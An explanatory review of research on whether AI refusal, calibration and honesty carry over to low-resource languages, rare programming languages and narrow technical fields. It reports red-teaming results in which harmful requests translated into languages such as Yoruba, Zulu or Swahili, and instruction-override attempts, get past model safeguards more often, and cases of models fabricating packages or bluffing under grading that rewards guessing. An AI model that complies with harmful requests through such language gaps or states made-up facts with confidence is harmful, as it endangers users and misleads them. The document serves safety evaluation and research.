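# Do honesty and safety behaviors carry over to low-resource languages, programming languages and technical fields?

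## Low-resource languages and the behaviors at stake

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write in many human and programming languages, but developers train them on much more text or code in some than in others. A *low-resource language* is a human or programming language with little text or code available for training. Developers also train models to decline harmful requests, to indicate accurately how sure they are, and not to make things up. Most of that training happens in English. Since about 2023, researchers have been measuring how well these behaviors carry over to languages such as Yoruba, less popular programming languages, and narrow technical fields.

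Two studies from 2026 illustrate the problem. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave six models 400 harmful requests in English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba, a West African language with around 42 million speakers. Native speakers graded a sample of the answers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, refused 47% of the requests in English and 1% in Yoruba, and the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 18% to 41%. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to recommend packages, the ready-made modules that programmers download from public registries, and checked whether each one existed. Of the packages that Google's Gemma 3 4B named, 12.1% did not exist for Python and 28.2% did not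 exist for Ruby.

Stronger models do better than those behind these two results, neither of which describes the best current systems. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. All five invented more in Python than in JavaScript. Both languages have plenty of public code, so the amount of training data cannot be the whole explanation.

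### Where the imbalance comes from

Developers build a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns grammar, facts and programming by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. In *post-training*, developers use a much smaller set of example conversations and ratings of answers to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some. English dominates the data in both stages.

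In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), English web text makes up 35% of the 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, code another 35%, science, mathematics and engineering 24%, and multilingual web text 5%. That is seven English web tokens for each multilingual one, although English is the language of only about half of all websites, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). (Website counts are a rough guide, since sites differ enormously in how much text they hold.) The scarcity of multilingual text in Beam's training was partly a choice. Its developers had collected 1.67 trillion multilingual tokens and used 1.19 trillion, while they went over the English web text one and a half times and the code more than twice.

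Even models designed around another language rely on English data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean-English model whose pretraining stages were between 73% and 90% English, with Korean never above 15.4%. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers raised German to 7.2% of the main pretraining phase, starting from a recipe that gave 5% to multilingual text.

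German and Korean are well supplied with training data compared with most languages. The experimental training mix in *TokEval* (2026), which weights 30 languages by their presence in a large web collection, contains 531,000 documents in Russian and 1,800 in Tamil. Tamil also has its own script, so text in other languages gives a model little exposure to its characters. All the code in the same mix is Python or JavaScript. A single user can be affected by both kinds of scarcity. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) notes that the developers of Granite-8B-code removed non-English data from the text they trained on. Someone asking that model in Swahili about a rare programming language would be badly served because both languages are scarce in its training data.

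Post-training data is harder to inspect because few developers publish it, but related research gives some indication of what it contains. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a significant and growing gap between English and other languages, even those with plenty of data. Safety training depends on large annotated datasets and on people to rate answers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, found that both are limited or missing for many languages. *Position: Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026) reports that developers who extend safety work beyond English tend to rely on translated datasets and smaller pools of raters.

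### What counts as low-resource

"Low-resource" refers to how much data exists in a language, not how many people speak it, and there is no agreed word count below which a language qualifies. Swahili and Yoruba have tens of millions of speakers each and still count as low-resource. Igala, a smaller Nigerian language, has even less data. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a small test of four West African languages including Igala, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but between 35% and 55% in the West African languages, with the worst result in Igala.

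Programming languages at least leave a public trail. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, counted repositories (public code projects) on the hosting site GitHub in July 2025:

| Language | Class | Public repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Python | high-resource | 21,500,000 |
| Java | high-resource | 18,700,000 |
| R | low-resource | 981,000 |
| Lua | low-resource | 517,000 |
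| Julia | low-resource | 81,000 |
| Racket | low-resource | 22,200 |
| Gleam | no-resource | 2,900 |
| MoonBit | no-resource | 400 |

A *no-resource language* has almost no training data. Typically, a company developed it for internal use and never published it. Outsiders cannot test models on such languages, so Giagnorio and colleagues used two very new public programming languages, Gleam and MoonBit, as stand-ins. The label can stop applying to a public language as more code is published. GitHub held 7 MoonBit repositories before March 2024, and a model with a later training cutoff will have seen more.

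Low-resource programming languages differ widely in how much code is available, with 44 times as many repositories for R as for Racket, and studies set different upper limits for the category. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation* (Joel, Wu and Fard, 2024) includes Rust, which has 3.5 million developers. It also includes Ruby, though it notes that an earlier classification rated Ruby "medium." *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) treats Julia as a moderate case, although one standard code collection has only 10,800 Julia samples, compared with 3.2 million for Python. A finding about "low-resource languages" may therefore concern Rust in one paper and Racket in another, so it is safer to compare results language by language.

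Joel and colleagues also cover COBOL, which is old but still widely used, and languages that serve one technical purpose, such as Verilog for designing chips and Ansible for configuring servers. These single-purpose languages overlap with the last category, low-resource technical fields, which are specialties with little public writing for a model to learn from. The term "low-resource" is least precise for this category. Science and engineering together make up nearly a quarter of Beam's training tokens, so only the narrow specialties are scarce, and nobody has a measure for them equivalent to the repository count.

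In all these settings, *transfer* means that a behavior trained in one language or field appears in another where developers trained it little or not at all.

### Refusal and over-refusal

*Refusal* means declining a harmful request or redirecting it safely. The *attack success rate* measures how often refusal fails, as the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The *harmless response rate* is the share whose answer did not facilitate the harm, so the two rates add up to 100%.

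A drop in refusals can overstate the rise in harmful answers, as GPT-4o mini's results show. In English, the model refused 47% of requests, gave harmful answers to 18%, and did neither for 35%. In Yoruba, refusals fell by 46 percentage points but harmful answers rose by only 23, while the share that was neither grew to 58%. The other half of the lost refusals became harmless replies, which either missed the point or engaged with the topic without helping anyone do damage.

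A low rate of harmful answers can also be mistaken for safety when the model didn't understand the requests. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to 13% of the English requests and 1% of the Yoruba ones, but the graders judged that it had understood just 8% of the Yoruba requests. Anyanwu and colleagues argue that a model that cannot understand a request has not handled it safely, and they recommend reporting comprehension next to every safety rate.

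*Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request. It matters because a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate but be useless. A model may also over-refuse more in a language it handles poorly, because it misreads harmless questions. A test can detect this only if it includes harmless requests, and many tests, including the Yoruba one, contain only harmful ones.

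### Calibration and abstention

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The confidence may be a figure in the model's output ("I am 90% sure") or one that researchers compute from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with that confidence are right.

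The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The *Brier score* works answer by answer. With $p_i$ the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

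$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right. All the answers fall in one confidence group, with a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.20. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. If the model had instead given 70% confidence every time, the ECE would drop to zero, but the Brier score would only fall to 0.21, because the model's confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers.

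An average across languages can also mask large errors in a language with few examples. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence. Of the 900 in English, 828 are right (92%), and of the 100 in Yoruba, 70 are right. Overall, 898 are right, so the pooled error is only 0.2 percentage points, but in Yoruba the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond Confidence* that ECE depends on how researchers choose the groups and can mask severe local errors. For low-resource languages, researchers can address this by computing ECE separately for each language.

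Confidence is most useful when it leads to *abstention*, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to answer because the system lacks the knowledge. (Declining because a request is harmful is refusal, and a test that merges the two can't distinguish ignorance from caution.) In the simplest scheme, the system answers only above some confidence threshold. This works well only if right answers rank above wrong ones in confidence, which good calibration does not guarantee. Rathnasuriya and Yang adjusted the confidence scores of CodeBERT, an older code model, on the task of spotting security flaws in C functions. Its ECE fell from 12.9% to about 2.2%, but the order of the answers hardly changed, so their measure of how accuracy improves as the least confident answers are dropped stayed near 0.754.

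### Fabrication, and the difference between knowing and admitting

*Fabrication* is stating as fact something the model made up, such as a nonexistent software package, court case or drug interaction. Many papers call it hallucination. Invented packages are convenient to study because researchers can check a registry to see whether a package exists. They are also a security risk because an attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install the package.

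Most of the shortfall in rare languages may come from ignorance rather than dishonesty. A model that lacks the capability to answer can still be honest, which here means signalling that it doesn't know and implies nothing about intent. On one set of hard programming tasks, four models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested solved between 59% and 89% in Python and Java but at most 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. These pass rates show a collapse of capability, but showing a collapse of honesty would also require evidence that the models presented their broken Gleam programs as confidently as their working Python ones.

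Honesty carries over to a low-resource language only if the model's confidence falls along with its knowledge. If its accuracy drops from 90% in English to 70% in Yoruba while its confidence stays at 90%, the model is overconfident in Yoruba by 20 percentage points.

Researchers have approached the question in six ways. Some use theory to work out when a learned behavior should generalize beyond its training examples. Others run *parallel tests*, giving a model the same items in several languages so that only the language differs. Registry counts do something similar for programming languages by checking package names against public lists. Other researchers measure models' internal activity as they process harmful and harmless requests. In training experiments, which test transfer most directly, researchers teach a model a behavior in one language and look for it in another. Developers also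 publish some of their own results, and records of deployed use add a little evidence from outside the laboratory.

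## What theory predicts

Statistical theory predicts that models will fabricate more often about facts their training data rarely mentions. There are two opposing arguments about refusal. One is that safety training may generalize less widely than ability. The other is that a model may learn concepts that work in every language, so that refusal carries over too.

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often a *base model*, meaning a model after pretraining but before post-training, gets arbitrary facts wrong. Arbitrary facts are ones that nobody can work out from a rule, such as a stranger's birthday. If the base model is calibrated, its error rate on these facts should be at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training data. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear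 only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and his 2025 co-author Vempala had published a simpler version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appeared only once, many others probably did not appear at all. Turing estimated the chance that the next item will be new as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appeared only once. If a model never saw an arbitrary fact, it can only guess or output "I don't know". A calibrated base model usually guesses, because it imitates its training text, and people mostly write down what they know.

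In full, with probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$ (364 for a birthday). The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It covers all the answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and equals the gap between how often the model produces such answers and how often they occur in its training text. A small $\delta$ is easier to achieve than a low ECE because $\delta$ concerns only one confidence threshold.

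Function names in a programming library are a similar case. Suppose each training example pairs a task with the function that performs it. These figures are invented:

| | Popular library | Rare library |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Functions that appear exactly once | 2,000 | 500 |
| Singleton rate | 0.2% | 25% |

The rare library has fewer functions that appear only once in the training data, but they make up a much larger share of that library's examples. The model would probably name the wrong function for about one in four questions about the rare library, compared with one in 500 for the popular one.

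These estimates are not guaranteed. With 2,000 examples, the third term of the formula is about 1.8, so the lower limit is negative and rules nothing out. The term is still about 0.12 with a million examples and falls to 0.015 only with 100 million. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit for a large training set as a whole, but is only suggestive about one small library.

Function names are also only partly arbitrary. A model that has seen `read_csv` may correctly guess `read_json`, and so make fewer errors than the limit. But the theorem assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails, as it would if programmers mostly asked about obscure functions.

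The theorem assumes a single way to write each fact, so what it predicts for human languages depends largely on whether the same fact in two languages counts as one fact or two. A fact that appears a thousand times in English and once in Yoruba is a singleton only if the model can't use its English knowledge when it answers in Yoruba.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on n-gram models, simple programs that predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts seen only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of invented statements rose roughly in a straight line from 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the singleton rate because miscalibration, which the formula subtracts, rose too. When Miao and Kearns made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, the rate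 of invented statements fell by half in some cases.

That trade-off matters because people use post-trained models, not base models. Post-training can change a model's calibration and can teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never fabricate anything if it looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know".

### Grading that rewards guessing

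Kalai and colleagues also argue that post-training hasn't removed the problem because common tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better choice however unsure the model is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests may be teaching them to bluff. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still scores better on average when the search finds nothing.

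They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays on average only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t$$

With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right loses eight points on average.

A habit of guessing produces the most errors where a model knows least. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model knows 90 of 100 functions in a popular library and 40 of 100 in a rare one. It always guesses when it doesn't know, and one guess in ten is right. If asked to name every function, it will give 9 wrong names for the popular library and 54 for the rare one, even though it is equally willing to guess in both.

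The argument shows which strategy is best under a given scoring rule, but not how far training pushes any particular model towards it. Developers also do most of their grading in English and popular programming languages, so a habit of guessing would have to transfer from those to affect answers in Yoruba or Racket code. The worst case is that the habit transfers without the model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know.

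### Why refusal might not carry over

In 2023, Wei and colleagues coined the term *mismatched generalization* for one way that safety training fails. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), a model's general abilities work in many settings because it learns them from a huge and varied body of data. Safety training uses much less data and tends to fit the patterns in that data too closely. For example, a model might learn enough Swahili in pretraining to follow a harmful request in that language, but learn to refuse almost entirely from English examples.

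*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already described a similar problem in systems that learn by trial and error, in which agents kept their skills in a new environment but pursued the wrong goal. The paper distinguishes this from incompetence, where an agent fails to do anything sensible in a new environment and can cause harm only by accident.

There is also some evidence that safe behavior is inherently harder to generalize than unsafe behavior. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher in drone navigation and office software tasks. The models copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but safe behavior carried over to new tasks considerably less well. The experiments varied the task, not the language, so they support the general idea but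 don't show that it applies to low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

Missing safety examples may not be the whole problem in low-resource languages, because adding them helped less there than in high-resource ones. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on safety data machine-translated into several languages. Among answers relevant to the request, training on example answers lowered the harmful share from 77.4% to 57.4% in high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 66.0% in high-resource languages and 78.0% in low-resource ones. Shen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was pretraining, which had taught the model too little of the low-resource languages for safety training to work well. Poor translations may also have contributed.

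### Why it might carry over

One reason to expect honesty and safety behaviors to transfer is evidence that models represent the same idea in similar ways across languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, produces its answers. Asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese activated the same core features for smallness and oppositeness. Anthropic reports that larger models share more of their features between languages. However, all three languages have plenty of training data, and the tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

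*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that inputs with the same meaning in different languages tend to have similar representations in a model's middle layers, and that this also applies to arithmetic and code. If models represent "harmful request" in this shared way, a model that learned to refuse such requests in English should also refuse them in any human or programming language that activates the same representation.

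Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, explain why languages come to share representations and why this may not be enough for behaviors to carry over. They constructed pairs of artificial languages with the same rules for meaning but different rules and symbols for words, and trained small models on them. In the middle layers, the two languages' representations became similar, meaning that sentences close together in one language had translations that were close together in the other. The similarity weakened as one language's share of the data fell. Two maps of a city can be similar in this sense even if one has north at the top and the other has east, but moving up the page leads north only on the first.

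For a behavior to transfer, the two languages also need *alignment*, meaning that the model encodes shared meaning along the same directions in both. Doshi and colleagues tested for this by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity in one language and applying it, unchanged, to the other. However much data the model had, the classifier transferred well only if that data included sentences that mixed the two languages. Halving the proportion of mixed text doubled the amount of data required. This is a serious obstacle for low-resource languages, which have little text. Real languages share names, numerals and loanwords, which the artificial languages in the study did not, and these may partly make up for a lack of mixed text.

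*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that an English model and separately trained models of Swahili, Amharic, Tagalog and Uzbek represented translated sentences in similar ways. Although the title uses the word "alignment", this is similarity in Doshi and colleagues' sense. Separate models have no common set of directions, so the finding can't show that a behavior trained in one language would carry over to another.

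Low-resource languages also cause problems nearer a model's output. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) compared 30 languages in nine open models and found that the less data a language had, the more its words bunched together in the final layers, which makes them harder to tell apart. A model may therefore process a request correctly in its middle layers and still produce a poor answer. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that harmfulness can still be detected inside models in low-resource languages, but the signal is weaker and often doesn't trigger a refusal.

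### Three conditions for a harmful answer

To give a useful answer to a harmful request, a model has to understand the request, not refuse it, and be competent enough to answer. The overall chance is the product of three factors:

$$P(\text{useful harmful answer}) = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{does not refuse} \mid \text{understands}) \times P(\text{competent} \mid \text{understands, does not refuse})$$

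Only the second factor measures whether refusal has transferred. With invented figures:

| Language | Understands | Does not refuse | Competent | Useful harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 100% | 5% | 95% | 4.8% |
| Low-resource | 85% | 60% | 70% | 35.7% |
| Very rare | 10% | 95% | 30% | 2.9% |

The model looks safer in the very rare language than in the high-resource one, although it refuses only 5% of the rare-language requests it understands. Better language skills alone would expose the missing safety training. If a later version understood 85% of requests, still refused 5% of those, and answered 70% of the rest competently, useful harmful answers would rise from 2.9% to 56.5%.

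Published results rarely separate all three factors. Shen and colleagues came close by reporting how often GPT-4's answers were relevant and how often the relevant ones were harmful. In Hausa, 76% of the answers were relevant and 32% of those were harmful, so about 24% of all answers were harmful. In Chinese, all the answers were relevant and none were harmful.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, directly measured comprehension in models that could fetch web pages. Four small open models correctly restated the aim of 99.2% of harmful requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. When these models fetched a page, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across the four languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%,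 so the models were less useful in these languages but no more cautious. Four commercial models understood the requests better, and their harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the four languages. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, call failures like those of the small models "incidental non-assistance" and found them often in African languages.

The formula simplifies by assuming that a model can't do harm with a request it doesn't understand. Yet the small models in Nawal and colleagues' tests gave harmful answers to 53.7% of such requests in the four languages (excluding those about copyright), probably because the pages they had fetched already contained harmful material. The second factor is also hard to measure fairly. As *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) warns, looking only at requests that a model understood changes which requests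 are being compared. For instance, if a model understands only the bluntest requests in Yoruba, those may also be the easiest to recognize as harmful.

### What each account predicts

The accounts of refusal make different predictions about requests that the model understands, and about what would close any gap with English:

| Account | Refusal of understood requests | Better language skills, same safety training | More safety examples in the language |
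|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | Well below English | More harmful answers | Gap closes |
| Transfer through shared concepts | Close to English | Little change in refusal | Little left to gain |
| Weak pretraining | Below English | Gap narrows | Little effect until the model knows the language better |

All three are compatible with few harmful answers in a very rare language, so a low overall rate there can't distinguish between them. The most informative languages are those a model understands well but had little safety training in.

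The single-occurrence result predicts that fabrication will depend on the share of facts a model saw only once in training, not just on the amount of text. A model could invent fewer names for a small library whose few functions appear in every tutorial than for a large, popular one. The argument about grading predicts that models will keep answering when they know less, and will say "I don't know" only slightly more often. If abstention transfers instead, it should increase roughly in proportion to what the model doesn't know. For example, a model that knows 40 of a library's 100 functions should decline most questions about the other 60.

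## Refusal tests with translated prompts and native speakers

Most parallel tests of refusal use harmful English requests translated into other languages. They generally find that models refuse less often in low-resource languages, but the size of the gap depends on the model, the translation and how graders count nonsensical answers. Native speakers can catch some translation and grading problems by checking the translated requests, grading the answers or talking to the models directly.

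### The first results, from 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The attack success rate reached 79% in low-resource languages and stayed below 15% in high-resource ones, as Lemofouet and colleagues note in their review. The 79% counts a request as successful if it got a harmful answer in at least one of several low-resource languages, so it indicates what an attacker willing to try them all could achieve. The highest rate for a single language was 53%, in Zulu, which is the rate someone who spoke only Zulu would have seen.

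Deng and colleagues released a second test, MultiJail, the same year. It contains 315 harmful requests in ten languages, with translations that native speakers checked. They classed a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. When users simply asked in their own language, harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues also tested deliberate misuse by adding a malicious instruction to each request.

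Models have improved since then, at least against single translated requests. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) gave seven commercial models 47 MultiJail requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski contrast these rates with the 83% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in Swahili. However, the older figure appears to come from the deliberate-misuse test, in which GPT-3.5 averaged about 81% across languages, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

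Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone no longer gets past the safeguards of commercial models, but their data support only a weaker claim. Every model had its lowest rate of harmful answers in English, and the overall difference between languages narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.089). With so few requests, a model's rate can also depend on a handful of answers. DeepSeek's 17.4% in Zulu represents about eight harmful answers. Anyanwu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, one of the seven models Marx and Dunaiski tested, gave harmful answers more than twice as often in Yoruba as in English. Whether a single request in a low-resource language gets past the safeguards still seems to depend on the model, the language and the choice of requests.

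### Why Swahili and Javanese differ so much

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on MultiJail before training them further. GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or not in natural sentences). The failure rates below count both unsafe and invalid answers, so they are not the usual attack success rates.

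| Language | Resource level | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 1% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Chinese | high | 6% | 11% | 4% | 6% |
| Italian | high | 5% | 23% | 9% | 14% |
| Vietnamese | high | 13% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Arabic | medium | 37% | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| Korean | medium | 16% | 17% | 9% | 13% |
| Thai | medium | 51% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
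| Bengali | low | 50% | 14% | 35% | 22% |
| Javanese | low | 10% | 39% | 16% | 20% |
| Swahili | low | 32% | 70% | 99% | 95% |
| Average | | 22% | 21% | 20% | 22% |

The four averages are almost the same, but the models fail in different languages. Llama 2 did better in Javanese than in Thai, and Llama 3 did worse in Italian than in Bengali. A language's resource level is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model will behave in it.

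Qwen3 8B failed on 95% of the Swahili requests but only 20% of the Javanese ones, although both languages are low-resource. Most of the difference probably comes from invalid answers. Qin and colleagues don't break down the original model's failures, but after one version of their training it still failed on 64% of the Swahili requests: 57% of requests got invalid answers and 7% got unsafe ones. In one example, the original model misread a harmful Swahili request as a question about paying for a wedding, then kept repeating the same few words. Qin and colleagues describe its reasoning as unsafe, but it looks more like a failure to understand.

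Other results are consistent with this. Qwen3 8B solved 31% of school mathematics problems in Swahili and 68% in Bengali, while Qwen2.5 7B solved 14% in Swahili and 66% in Bengali. Neither test of general ability included Javanese. The models may have done better in Javanese because it is related to Indonesian and shares many words with it. Qwen3 8B answered 71% of general-knowledge questions correctly in Indonesian, compared with 43% in Swahili. But nobody has tested this directly, and it would not explain Llama 3's high failure rate in Javanese.

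Llama 3 8B is more worrying. In Swahili, it got 30% of the mathematics problems right, about the same as Qwen3 8B, and failed on 70% of the harmful requests. Qin and colleagues report that invalid answers were negligible for every model and language except the Qwen models in Swahili. If so, most of Llama 3's failures were unsafe answers. Two models with a similar command of a language can therefore fail in different ways, one by producing nonsense and the other by complying, and a failure rate that counts both doesn't show which occurred.

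### Four West African languages

In Faruna's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. This order roughly matches the amount of online text in each language, as one would expect if refusal depended on training data. But each language had only 14 prompts, so a single prompt changes the rate by about 7 percentage points, and the difference between Yoruba and Igala is only about three prompts. The difference between English and Igala is about eight prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance.

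The prompts are also not exact equivalents across languages. Faruna wrote the West African prompts directly in each language to make them sound natural, and they are less blunt than the English ones. Faruna argues that language mattered more than wording, but the test can't separate the two effects because both changed together. A fairer comparison would include equally indirect English prompts.

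The grading probably widened the gap too. Faruna's program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained an English phrase such as "I cannot" or was shorter than 20 words. As Faruna acknowledges, a longer refusal written entirely in Igala would therefore count as compliance. But some of the gap is real, since Faruna describes one harmful answer in each of the four languages to a request that got no such answer in English.

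Faruna proposes a measure called Refusal Centroid Drift, the share of English refusals lost in another language:

$$\text{RCD}(L) = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{EN}}$$

Here $R_L$ is the refusal rate in language $L$ and $R_{EN}$ is the rate in English. For Igala, the formula gives 1 − 35/90 = 0.61. The published value is 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates, and the published values for the other three languages are also differences. Despite its name, the measure is calculated only from refusal counts, not from a model's internal activity.

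### A joint test by AI safety institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages. Their main aim was to work out how to run such tests, so the results identify the models only as A and B.

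The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, using both people and software, and native speakers checked the results. The full set for one language had 699 prompts:

| Category | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Attempts to override a model's instructions | 251 |
| Privacy | 148 |
| Intellectual property | 100 |
| Violent crime | 100 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 |

A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then reviewed the answers in each language and replaced any of the model's judgments they disagreed with.

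On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Model A stayed above 80% in every language and Model B above 60%. Other languages, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, generally scored slightly lower than English, but none by more than about 10 to 15%. The institutes traced over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote rather than differences between annotators.

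The results behind these averages varied widely by category. Both models did worst on attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, the share of acceptable answers fell to about 50% for at least one model. In Japanese, such attempts succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model and 33% against the other, compared with 26.3% and 23% in English. The Korean team examined 127 cases in which the outcome differed between Korean and English because the model's answers differed. The attempt succeeded only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in the other 29.

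Results for ordinary harmful requests were much closer to English and sometimes better. The French team found a gap that averaged about one percentage point, with results 6 to 8 points better than English on questions about private information and 8 to 10 points worse on override attempts. English was weak on privacy, where its share of acceptable responses was about 8% below that of the best other language for Model A and 14% below for Model B.

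The mix of prompts therefore affects how safe a language looks. Canada's team found no clear difference between Cantonese and English, but it tested Cantonese only on privacy and intellectual property, and left out the override attempts that caused the most problems elsewhere. The Farsi test, which also left them out, found that in 21 of 496 pairs of answers, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not. In most of those 21, the Farsi answer was broadly safe but included an unsafe detail, such as advice to confront a neighbour who was making illegal guns.

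The two models differed most in Swahili, where their shares of acceptable answers were up to 31 percentage points apart in some categories. Kenya's team also saw many answers that mixed Swahili with English, repeated the prompt or addressed a different question.

Many of the answers were not in the language of the prompt at all:

| Language of the prompt | What the models answered in |
|---|---|
| Telugu | One model used English more than 75% of the time |
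| Cantonese | One model used English for 50% of answers and Mandarin for 42%; the other used Mandarin for 43% and a Cantonese-Mandarin mixture for 42% |
| Farsi | Model B used English 35% of the time |
| Japanese | 62% of answers to one set of prompts were in English |

When a model answers a Telugu prompt in English, it is harder to judge how safe the model is in Telugu, because its English safety training may be helping. Switching to English did not always help, though. Both models refused when asked in English about a deceptive advertising campaign, but when asked in Telugu, both replied in English and one gave step-by-step instructions.

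Annotators also marked many Telugu answers as harmless only because they were unrelated to the question. Canada's team noted that the models almost never replied that they couldn't understand the language, which would have been the right response to most of the prompts.

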